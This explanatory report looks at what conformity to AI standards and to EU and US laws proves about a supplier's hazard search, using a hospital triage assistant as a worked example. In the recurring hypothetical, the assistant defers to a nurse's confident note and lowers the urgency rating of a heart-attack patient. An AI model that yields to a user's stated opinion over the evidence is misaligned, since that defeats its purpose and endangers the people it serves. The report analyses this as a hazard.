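5. Citation. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.
6. Presumption. From then on, the law treats anyone who meets the standard as meeting the requirements it covers, unless somebody shows otherwise.

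For step 4, the Commission uses a checklist, which it tried out on all the draft AI standards in February 2025. Reviewers check whether the text is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, whether the tests are reproducible, and whether the requirements concern the product's design and properties rather than the company's competence or resources. The last criterion favours direct evidence over process evidence. A standard for a quality management system can hardly meet it, but one was needed because Article 17 of the Act requires companies to have such a system.

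The European Commission's published answers to common questions about the standards say that the presumption in step 6 "shifts the regulatory burden of proof" to public authorities, which then have to disprove conformity. The presumption is not evidence about the assistant. A supplier that met EN 18286 on 13 October 2026 had no presumption until the next day, when the citation took effect. Its hazard register was the same on both days, so the officer should have the same confidence in it.

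An authority can rebut the presumption. Suppose a national inspector tests the assistant and finds that a nurse's note reading "nothing cardiac" lowers the rating of a patient with a heart attack. The inspector might discover that the supplier never followed the standard, in which case the presumption never applied. If the supplier did follow the standard and the assistant still breaches the Act, the inspector can attribute the breach to a shortcoming in the standard. The Act also doesn't treat compliance as proof of safety, since it lets an authority order changes to a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still endangers people's health.

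National governments and the European Parliament can also make a formal objection to the standard itself. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

### What Article 9 requires, and from when

Article 9 is the part of the Act that deals with finding hazards. It applies to the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, which here is the supplier. Throughout the system's life, the provider must:

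- identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
- estimate and evaluate the risks from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- evaluate other risks that emerge from data collected after release;
- take suitable measures against these risks.

The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, a question the supplier's HAZOP did not cover.

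Article 9 comes closer to requiring coverage than any of the five standards. The missing nurse's note breaks no clear requirement of ISO/IEC 42001. Under Article 9, however, an inspector could argue that the supplier had a duty to identify the risk because it was foreseeable, even if the supplier ran its meetings well. The argument would be strong because researchers have published experiments on models that defer to confident users.

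The duty still has limits. A tendency that nobody has yet described is neither known nor reasonably foreseeable, so a provider could comply fully with Article 9 and miss it. The article also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design and development or by providing technical information. If the nurses rely on the assistant because the triage desk is understaffed, the supplier could argue that staffing is the hospital's responsibility.

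The supplier doesn't have to meet Article 9 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late.

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

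The triage assistant could belong in both rows, because software that informs treatment decisions is often a medical device. The European Union has now clarified that the provider of such a system should follow the assessment procedure in the product law, which for most medical software of this kind means an assessment by an outside body. If the assistant is not a medical device, the supplier can do the assessment itself. The officer should therefore ask the supplier how it classifies the assistant and which date it is working towards.

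A hospital that buys an AI system before the relevant date can't count on the Act to protect it later, because the high-risk duties generally apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. The hospital can instead write the Article 9 duties into its purchase agreement.

### What EN 18286 covers

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced on 30 July that the first standard supporting the Act had been published. The standard sets requirements for the quality management systems of AI system providers in any sector. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced this five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea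 publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

The officer can find what a presumption covers at the back of the harmonised standard, in an annex usually called Annex ZA that matches the standard's clauses to the AI Act's requirements. The annex in EN 18286 lists Article 17(1), on the quality management system, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date. The annex does not list Article 9.

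| Duty | Does EN 18286 give a presumption? | What this means for the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Article 17(1): have a quality management system | Yes | An inspector has to show that the system falls short |
| Article 11(1), first sentence: prepare the documentation in time and update it | Yes | An inspector has to show that it was late or out of date |
| Article 9: identify and manage risks | No | The supplier has to show that its search was adequate |
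| Articles 10 and 12 to 15: data, logs, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | No | The supplier has to show that the assistant meets each one |

If the supplier is presumed to meet Article 17(1), that is a weak argument for presuming it meets Article 9 as well, even though the quality management system must include the risk management system that Article 9 describes. Article 17 requires the company to include procedures and people for risk management in its quality system. Article 9 sets out what that risk management has to achieve, which the annex does not cover. An auditor could find that the procedure is in order but the nurse's note is missing from the register, as with ISO/IEC 42001.

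Companies that sell standards and certification have not always been careful about these limits. In a July 2026 press release, BSI wrote that EN 18286 could help organisations manage risk "whilst providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The Commission had not yet cited the standard, so it gave no such presumption. Even after citation, the presumption covers only one of the Act's many articles and a small part of another. A supplier that copied its sentence from such a press release may have done so in good faith.

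The supplier could accurately say, "We conform to EN 18286 and will therefore have a presumption of conformity with Article 17(1) and the first sentence of Article 11(1) when those duties begin to apply." The officer should also ask who checked the conformance, since a supplier can make this statement about itself. A small supplier may have less to show than the standard requires, because the 2026 amendments extended the simplified way of meeting the quality management system duty from the very smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones.

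The officer may be able to read EN 18286 without buying it. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards on request, and EN 18286 became such a standard when the Commission cited it.

### The Commission's case against ISO/IEC 42001

The supplier already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the EU needed another management standard because the Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for meeting Article 17. European standards bodies prefer to adopt international standards when they can, and the Commission had considered adopting this one.

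It gave two reasons in its reply to the Ombudsman. The first was a "foundational" difference in the concept of risk, since ISO/IEC 42001 uses the definition based on uncertainty and objectives, while the Act is concerned with the probability and severity of harm. The second was that the management systems have different purposes. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage its AI work responsibly in light of its own objectives, while the Act requires a system that ensures a provider complies with the law. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, had raised a similar objection to international AI standards, which look at risk mainly from the perspective of the organisation rather than that of the people its systems affect.

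The practical gaps are easier to check. BSI (2026) compared ISO/IEC 42001 with six things that Article 17 needs, in slides for a webinar:

| Article 17 needs | ISO/IEC 42001 provides |
|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing |
| Design, verification and validation for each AI system | Requirements for processes, with optional controls |
| Procedures for managing data | Optional controls |
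| Monitoring of the system after release | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities | Nothing |

BSI sells training and certification for both standards, so it benefits if companies think they need the two together, but its comparison is consistent with the Commission's conclusion. The fourth row matters most for coverage. A supplier can evaluate its own performance by counting completed audits and training courses, without learning how nurses use the notes box. Monitoring the assistant after release is much more likely to show how they use it.

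The Commission was deciding whether ISO/IEC 42001 could support a legal presumption, not whether certified suppliers are better at finding hazards. The officer can therefore keep giving the certificate the same modest weight. A supplier can also reuse its ISO/IEC 42001 records to prepare for the Act, as long as it does not present the certificate as proof of compliance with it.

### The draft standard on risk management

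The standard that would apply directly to Article 9 is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), known as prEN 18228, went out for enquiry in May 2026 with a cover notice that it should not yet be called a European Standard. It still needs a formal vote and the Commission's review and citation, and its text can change during that process. If the supplier claims to conform to it now, the officer should ask for the draft's date.

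The draft is stricter about whose risks count than the standards the supplier has cited so far. It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and is not meant for managing risks to organisations. Under this definition, the supplier could not ignore the patients who type short, vague accounts merely because they hardly affect its business objectives.

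Clause 6.2 divides the identification of risks into four parts. Each would give the supplier's team another chance to think of the nurse's note:

| Clause | Subject | Question for the triage team |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2.1 | Intended purpose | What do the instructions tell nurses to put in the notes box? |
| 6.2.2 | Reasonably foreseeable misuse | What else will nurses put there on a busy night? |
| 6.2.3 | Characteristics of the AI system related to risks | How does the model respond to a confident opinion? |
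| 6.2.4 | Hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations | How could a note lead to a patient with a heart attack going back to the waiting room? |

The draft handles misuse better than the HAZOP does. It defines foreseeable misuse much as Guide 51 does, in words taken from the Act, and adds that misuse can be unintentional. If the instructions reserve the notes box for observations, a nurse who types an opinion there is misusing the assistant, probably without knowing it. Without that restriction, typing an opinion is ordinary use. The team has to consider the behaviour in either case, but the clause headings don't identify it, so somebody still has to know or find out that nurses do this.

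Annex A offers some help, with about five pages of example hazards and related scenarios, situations and harms. It is informative, not mandatory, so a supplier can conform without using it. CEN-CENELEC had good reasons for this, because a compulsory list would go out of date and include many hazards irrelevant to a given system. Suppliers might also stop searching when they reached the end of it. The officer can still ask for a copy of the annex with the supplier's answer beside each example. This would take an afternoon to prepare and would quickly show whether the team had read the annex.

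Clause 9.4 of the draft, "Completeness of risk control", may not guarantee coverage, although a supplier might cite it as if it did. The draft borrows several ideas from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, whose clause on completeness requires a manufacturer to check that it has dealt with every hazardous situation it identified. If the draft uses "completeness" in the same way, a supplier could satisfy Clause 9.4 with a register that omits half of the important hazards.

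The draft also refers suppliers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and notes that this doesn't necessarily include the latest experimental research. That is sensible for choosing safety measures, because a hospital would not want an untested filter. It is less helpful for finding hazards, because the first sign of a new tendency in a general-purpose model is often a recently published experiment. A supplier could argue that it did not need to consider such a result until it became accepted knowledge.

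### Criteria without levels

The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, but it does not set the acceptable level. As under ISO/IEC 42001, the supplier chooses that level, and also what to compare the assistant with. For example, the assistant might under-rate one in 50 heart attacks without chest pain, while nurses working alone under-rate one in 30. A supplier whose criterion is "no worse than unaided nurses" could accept that risk, but one that allows only one in 100 could not. Both criteria are objective, and the draft would permit either.

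The committee could hardly have set a single number to suit triage, recruitment and border control. An annex on the evidence behind the criteria suggests that suppliers will have to justify their choices. Even so, the draft may not satisfy the Commission's checklist, under which standards should leave no room for arbitrary choices. When the Commission reviewed earlier drafts of the AI standards in February 2025, one of the main problems it found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

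If the Commission cites the standard, a supplier that follows it will have a presumption of conformity with Article 9, to the extent that the final Annex ZA allows. The officer would then find the supplier's original claim harder to challenge, because the presumption would cover the hazard search itself. The presumption would determine who has to prove that the search was inadequate, but it still wouldn't show how many hazards the supplier missed.

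The 2026 amendments add one more stage for medical devices. The Commission is to ask for further standards for companies that must meet both the AI Act and another product law, so that they don't have to test and document everything twice. These standards are supposed to build on the ones already cited, so the supplier is unlikely to have one soon.

### Who writes the standards

Following a standard can give a company a legal presumption of conformity, so it matters who wrote the standard. Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, about 55 per cent in all, while 9 per cent represented civil society. Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from American companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM.

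The group also objected that the committee publishes neither its minutes nor a list of participants. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) said that the Commission was not responsible for the technical content of the standards, though it could decide whether to endorse them. The group then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The complaint relied partly on a 2016 ruling by the Court of Justice that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

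In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process in detail and said it was doing so. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, where they advised on the law but did not draft or vote. The Commission defended industry's role by saying that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the results. It argued that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude every company that makes AI systems.

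The Commission also disputed the numbers. It cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. The two counts may have classified people differently, since a self-employed consultant could be "independent" in one and a consultancy in the other. The questionnaire also covers only the people who answered it. Outsiders can't easily resolve the disagreement, because the Commission says even its own officials can see only which national standards body appointed each expert.

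According to the reply, a small-business association leads the working group responsible for the risk management standard, which may be the reply's most relevant detail for hazard identification. Consumer representatives have experts in all the working groups. These facts make domination by a few companies less likely in this case, but they don't show who proposed or removed a particular example in Annex A.

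The Commission had argued that the Court's 2024 ruling on disclosure does not apply to minutes and drafts, because they are not part of EU law. This did not fully satisfy the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might extend to such documents. In her decision of 25 November, she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of the standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). But she suggested ways to make the standards bodies more open, and two days later she publicised the request in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards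 for AI* (2026).

Engineers at model companies know about failures that nurses may not, and a committee without them would write a worse list of hazards. But they also have a reason to prefer flexible wording, because a precise requirement is easier to fail. If the committee published its minutes, the officer could see whether anyone had proposed a firmer clause on foreseeable misuse and, if so, why the committee rejected it.

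### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The company that developed the assistant's underlying model has had separate duties under the Act since August 2025. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks arising from what these models can do. The Commission has endorsed a voluntary Code of Practice to help them comply.

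Under the Code, developers identify systemic risks in two ways. They must always consider four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also search for others, starting from broad headings such as public health and fundamental rights, and drawing on what they know about their model, similar models and past incidents. For each identified risk, they write scenarios of how it could come about. The open-ended search is valuable because developers' own safety frameworks had scored very poorly on looking for new kinds of risk. But developers choose much of the method themselves, and they can follow the procedure without finding any new risks.

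Even a good search would probably not turn up the nurse's note, because its consequences at one hospital are too small to be systemic, although those of a model that deferred to clinicians in thousands of hospitals might be. A developer's adherence to the Code therefore gives little information about hazards at the triage desk.

Much of the Code concerns how the developer organises its work. Commitment 8, for example, requires the developer to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risks, and to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets this commitment and provides a detailed checklist. A completed checklist would be the same kind of process evidence as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

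Adherence to the Code also has a weaker legal effect than conformity with a harmonised standard. A developer can rely on the Code to demonstrate that it meets its duties, and one that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other adequate means. But the Commission states that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity, and the ones now in preparation concern high-risk systems. A developer is therefore wrong to say that signing the Code makes its model "presumed compliant".

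The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has started to question developers about safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. On 16 November, the AI Office had also briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work. Being questioned does not mean that either company broke the law, but the questioning is encouraging for coverage. An incident is direct evidence of a risk, and a regulator can ask whether the developer had identified that risk beforehand. The answers would be useful to hospitals if the Commission published them.

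A national authority would normally supervise the triage assistant, while the AI Office would supervise the underlying model. With some exceptions, the 2026 amendments give the AI Office exclusive responsibility for a system built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group of companies makes both. Here, the supplier and the model developer are separate companies. The two regulators could each reasonably assume that the other was examining how the model treats a nurse's opinion.

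The supplier can address this gap because the Act requires model developers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. The officer should ask to see that information and check whether it covers deference to users. If it doesn't, the supplier can ask the developer about it in writing and keep the reply with the hazard register.

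## Using conformance before United States regulators and courts

In the United States, the legal effect of a supplier's documents depends on which authority is reviewing them. Federal agencies regulate dangerous chemicals and medical devices, several states have passed laws on AI, and courts decide what a company owes to someone it has injured. Conformance may meet all or part of a legal duty. It may create a presumption that the other side must rebut, or a defence that the company usually has to prove. Some laws only require a company to disclose its practices. The table shows the legal position in early December 2026.

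| Regime | Status | What conformance earns | Does anyone look at what the search found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical safety rule | In force | Part of a duty met | Yes, inspectors can read the analysis |
| Federal review of medical devices | In force | Part of a duty met, with less to submit | Yes, reviewers read the risk file and test results |
| Colorado, 2024 law | Repealed before it took effect | A presumption and a defence | Partly |
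| Colorado, 2026 law | Due to start on 1 January 2027 | Nothing; the law requires disclosure | Only risks the developer already knows |
| Texas | In force | A defence, if the company also found its own violation | Only that violation |
| California | In force | Only a disclosure | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments; serious incidents |
| New York | Due to start on 1 January 2027 | Only a disclosure | Much as in California |
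| Negligence law | In force | Evidence of due care | Yes, after an injury |

### The chemical safety rule

The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, requires a process hazard analysis wherever an employer keeps more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals. The rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, allows the employer to use what-if questions, a checklist, both together, HAZOP, FMEA, fault tree analysis or an appropriate equivalent.

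Whichever method the employer chooses, the analysis must address:

- the hazards of the process;
- earlier incidents that could have been catastrophic;
- the controls against these hazards, and the consequences if they fail;
- the location of the plant;
- human factors.

The team must include someone with experience of that particular process and someone who knows the analysis method. The employer must also consult its workers, deal promptly with the team's recommendations, and update the analysis at least every five years.

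Doing a HAZOP therefore meets only one of several requirements. If the team ignored an earlier explosion at the same plant, an inspector can cite the employer even if the worksheet has an answer for every guide word. The Environmental Protection Agency's parallel rule, reproduced by J. J. Keller, lists the same methods and accepts analyses done for OSHA, so one study can serve both agencies.

A similar rule for AI would have required the triage supplier to review past incidents and write something under "human factors", where the nurse's note belongs. Companies covered by the chemical rule have still missed serious hazards, but the rule at least gives inspectors a legal basis for asking what is in the analysis.

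### What the FDA accepts and what it still reviews

The triage assistant is probably a medical device under federal law. Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, but only if those professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A triage nurse with a minute per patient can hardly do that when the advice comes from a general-purpose model.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. A maker that follows a recognised standard can send the FDA a declaration of conformity. The agency must accept the declaration unless the supporting data fail to show conformity or the standard does not apply to the device. If the standard is based on a laboratory test, such as one for electrical safety, the maker may not have to submit the full test report with the declaration.

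ISO 14971 contains no such test. A maker that submits a declaration doesn't have to invent and justify its own method of risk management, but the FDA still wants to see the results. In its 2023 guidance on device software, the agency asks for the risk management plan, the risk assessment, a final report and evidence that the software works. It can also ask for the data behind a declaration. A device can conform to every recognised standard and still fail to get permission for sale.

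The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, covers the product in more detail. In it, the FDA asks makers to describe the model and its data, report how well it performs for different groups of patients, and explain how they will monitor it after release. The agency also points out risks that arise when users lack or misunderstand information. Guidance isn't binding, and drafts change, so a supplier that claims to follow it should state which version it used.

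One part of the FDA's review could have exposed the nurse's note. For devices where a user's mistake could cause serious harm, the agency expects makers to observe at least 15 representative users from each user group in realistic conditions. If one nurse in ten types opinions into the notes box, the chance that at least one of 15 does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79 per cent. Someone would then have to notice that the note had changed the rating, which is easy to miss unless the tester enters the same patient again without it.

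After a device is sold, its maker must report to the FDA when it learns that the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, normally within 30 days. Hospitals must file their own reports within ten working days. The hospital's officer can compare these reports with the supplier's register to find hazards missing from the register.

### Colorado's offer, and its repeal

The nearest American equivalent to the EU's presumption was the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a state law that never took effect. It would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It also would have offered two rewards.

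The first was a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care for anyone who met the law's own requirements and the attorney general's rules. An organisation using high-risk AI generally needed a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Risk Management Framework from the federal standards agency NIST, or an equivalent. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 did not create the presumption on its own.

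The second reward was a defence for a company that had broken the law. The company had to be following both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent framework, but certification alone was not enough. It also had to show that it had discovered and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review.

Both rewards applied only when the attorney general sued, so neither would have helped the supplier in a lawsuit by an injured patient. The law also covered only discrimination, so it would not have applied to a model that deferred to nurses equally for every patient. It might have covered two of the assistant's other hazards. Women are more likely than men to have a heart attack without chest pain, and the law's list of protected traits included limited proficiency in English, which could describe some of the patients who type short, vague accounts.

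Colorado postponed its 2024 AI law from February to June 2026. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, and Ropes & Gray (2026) confirm that the 2024 version will not take effect. A supplier that still advertises its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a safe harbour in Colorado is relying on a law that has been repealed.

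The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), has no presumption of reasonable care and no defence for following a framework. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that the bill also drops the impact assessments and risk management programmes. Developers must instead tell their customers about known limitations, risks and harmful uses. This duty gives a supplier little reason to test whether its model defers to nurses, because a supplier that never tested for this has nothing to disclose about it.

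The 2026 law also defines meaningful human review, which a person can request after an adverse decision. Among other things, the reviewer must not "default to the system output". The law has no matching provision for a system that defaults to the human's opinion.

Most of the new law would not apply to the triage assistant anyway. The law largely exempts medical devices under FDA oversight, hospitals covered by federal health privacy law, and the contractors that serve those hospitals. A lawsuit by the AI developer xAI could delay the law's start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

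### The Texas defence and the NIST framework

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the only one of these state AI laws in force that offers a defence for following a framework. It also presumes that everyone used the reasonable care the law requires, until the attorney general shows otherwise. A company doesn't have to conform to any standard or framework to get this presumption.

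Under the defence, a company is not liable if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, including feedback and testing. Internal review also counts, but only if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. A company that discovers a violation through testing doesn't need to comply with a framework. DLA Piper (2025) describes substantial compliance as if it were a separate safe harbour, but the law also requires the company to have discovered the violation.

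NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Most hazard identification happens under "map", where an organisation describes how people will use a system and what harm could result. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which lists about 200 suggested actions and 12 risks, including those that arise when people work with AI systems.

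Substantial compliance with 200 suggestions is hard to define. A court might accept that a company followed 150 of them, or it might look for the few that mattered to the case. The law also refers to the most recent version of the profile, so NIST can change what a Texas company has to do by publishing a revision.

The defence would seldom matter to the triage supplier, because most of the Texas prohibitions depend on intent. They cover, for example, systems deliberately designed to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. The supplier would not break them if its assistant accidentally underestimated the urgency of a heart attack. The hospital would have to tell patients that it uses AI in their care, and the attorney general could demand the supplier's list of known limitations after a complaint.

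### Published frameworks in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to companies that develop the most capable models, so they concern the developer of the assistant's underlying model rather than the supplier. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). It requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework, as set out in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which reproduces part of the act.

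The framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but the developer does not have to adopt any particular standard. Once it publishes a commitment, such as examining every new model with STPA, it has a legal duty to keep that commitment. The officer can therefore press the developer harder with a quote from its framework than with one from a marketing page.

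The duty is only as demanding as the framework, and Stelling and colleagues found almost nothing in such frameworks about looking for new kinds of risk. The law also sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, which is far above the harm to a patient sent back to the waiting room.

SB 53 produces some direct evidence. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. An outsider can compare an incident with the earlier summary and see whether the developer had expected anything like it.

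New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Davis Polk (2026) expl(ains) that large developers must implement, publish and follow their frameworks from 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* compares the act with California's law. Both laws define a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, while New York's can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

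The legislatures acknowledged these limits. The findings in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) and in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* state that the aim is transparency, and they leave safety partly to the developers' own "due care". New York could still go further, because the RAISE Act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026) would require minimum standards for the frameworks. A developer could then be found noncompliant for what its framework contains, as well as for not keeping the promises in it. Legilist's *S 10456* (2026) lists the bill as in committee since May.

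### Whether the state laws will last

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An order to agencies does not itself repeal a state law, and in late November 2026 the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that no president or agency can, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026).

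Congress can override state laws, and members of both chambers have drafted bills that would:

- A bipartisan House draft from June 2026, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would suspend some state laws for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* specifies that these are laws "targeting the development of AI models", and that large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks.
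- A Senate draft from September would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Neither had become law by early December. The House wording seems aimed more at laws like California's and New York's than at rules for hospitals. When the Texas governor signed the Legislature's bill in 2025, he told state agencies to protect their federal funding if Congress ever bars states from enforcing such rules.

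### After a patient comes to harm

Suppose the hazard of the nurse's note injures someone. The assistant defers to the nurse and lowers the rating of a 58-year-old woman, who then has a heart attack in the waiting room. She survives with permanent heart damage and sues both the supplier and the hospital.

The four states' AI laws give her no new right to sue and give the supplier no defence against her. Her main claim would be negligence, meaning that the supplier injured her by failing to take reasonable care. American courts generally admit conformity with an industry standard as evidence of reasonable care, but seldom treat it as conclusive.

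The best-known case is *The T.J. Hooper*, decided in 1932. Two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, so these owners had followed the custom of their trade. Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

Courts treat safety laws similarly. Obeying one is evidence of due care but does not rule out negligence. In many states, breaking one can establish negligence by itself.

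At trial, the supplier would show the jury its HAZOP worksheet with 192 answers, its task list and its certificate. These records are relevant because they show that trained people spent time looking for hazards. But the patient's lawyers would use the same records, and the standards the supplier cited, against it. They would point out that the team left out the guide word "reverse", that the supplier skipped the two military tasks most concerned with users, and that IEC had advised designers as early as 2001 to consider foreseeable misuse. They would also present the published experiments on models that defer to confident users.

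Hand later put the test for negligence as an inequality. A precaution is one that a reasonable person would take if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose the nurse's note would seriously injure one patient in 500,000. A hospital with 100,000 emergency patients a year could expect 0.2 such injuries annually. At $3 million each, the expected loss is $600,000 a year. Testing the assistant on several hundred cases, with and without a misleading note, might cost $20,000. On these invented figures the supplier should have run the test.

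The supplier's best reply is that negligence depends on the probability of injury (P) that a reasonable company could have foreseen at the time, not on what everyone knows after the injury. If nobody had yet described a model deferring to its users, that probability would have looked close to zero, and the HAZOP records would be a strong defence. The court would then find that the supplier had been diligent, even though its register had missed the hazard. A verdict for the supplier in an earlier case therefore wouldn't prove to the hospital that the register's coverage was good.

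Three other parts of the law change the value of conformance:

- Doctors. Many states judge doctors mainly by the customary practice of their profession, so following custom protects them more than it protects a software company.
- Federal approval. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many state lawsuits over a device's safety. Most device software reaches the market by an easier route, comparison with an existing device, which usually leaves such lawsuits open.
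- Strict liability. A patient can sometimes sue over a defective product without proving carelessness. In 2023 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's decision to keep a scaffold maker's evidence of conformity with industry standards from the jury in such a case. Courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

The hospital also has a problem, because its safety officer spotted the nurse's note in the supplier's worksheet months before the injury, and the patient's lawyers can probably obtain the officer's file. If the hospital bought the assistant and didn't warn anyone at the triage desk, the lawyers can use the file to show that it knew of the hazard. The supplier's certificate would be little help to the hospital, since it doesn't cover how the hospital handled the warning.

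### The argument over safe harbours

Supporters of safe harbours argue that "reasonable care" gives companies little guidance in advance. A supplier with eight employees can't predict what a jury will think in three years, but it can work through the NIST framework and know when it has finished. They also argue that legal protection gives companies a reason to adopt voluntary standards that would otherwise cost money and bring in few customers. Ohio has had a safe harbour for data breaches since 2018. A company whose cybersecurity programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework can use that as a defence if sued over a breach, which is more than Colorado or Texas offered for AI.

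Safe harbours could also encourage companies to search for hazards more honestly. If any worksheet entry may be used as evidence in court, a cautious lawyer will advise the team to write less. A defence for companies that find and fix their own violations, like the one in Texas, makes it safer to look for hazards and record them.

Critics answer that a safe harbour rewards whatever is easiest to document. In the invented example used earlier to judge conformance, 80 of 100 suppliers with poor coverage passed an ordinary check. If passing gave a full defence, those 80 would escape liability for the hazards they missed, and patients would bear the losses. Suppliers would also have less reason to look for hazards outside the framework.

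The critics are right to object to a defence that depends on conformance alone. The repealed Colorado defence was better designed because it required a company to discover and cure the violation as well as follow the frameworks. The triage supplier could not have met that test for the nurse's note, regardless of its certificates. The weakness of the Colorado and Texas laws is that they reward companies for finding discrimination or deliberate misuse, but not for finding hazards that could injure a patient.

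A legislature that wanted better coverage could tie the defence to the register. A supplier would file a dated copy with the regulator before release and update it after each change of model. It could then use the defence only for hazards in the register, and only if it had tested a safeguard against each one. Without the testing requirement, suppliers would list every hazard they could think of but address very few of them.
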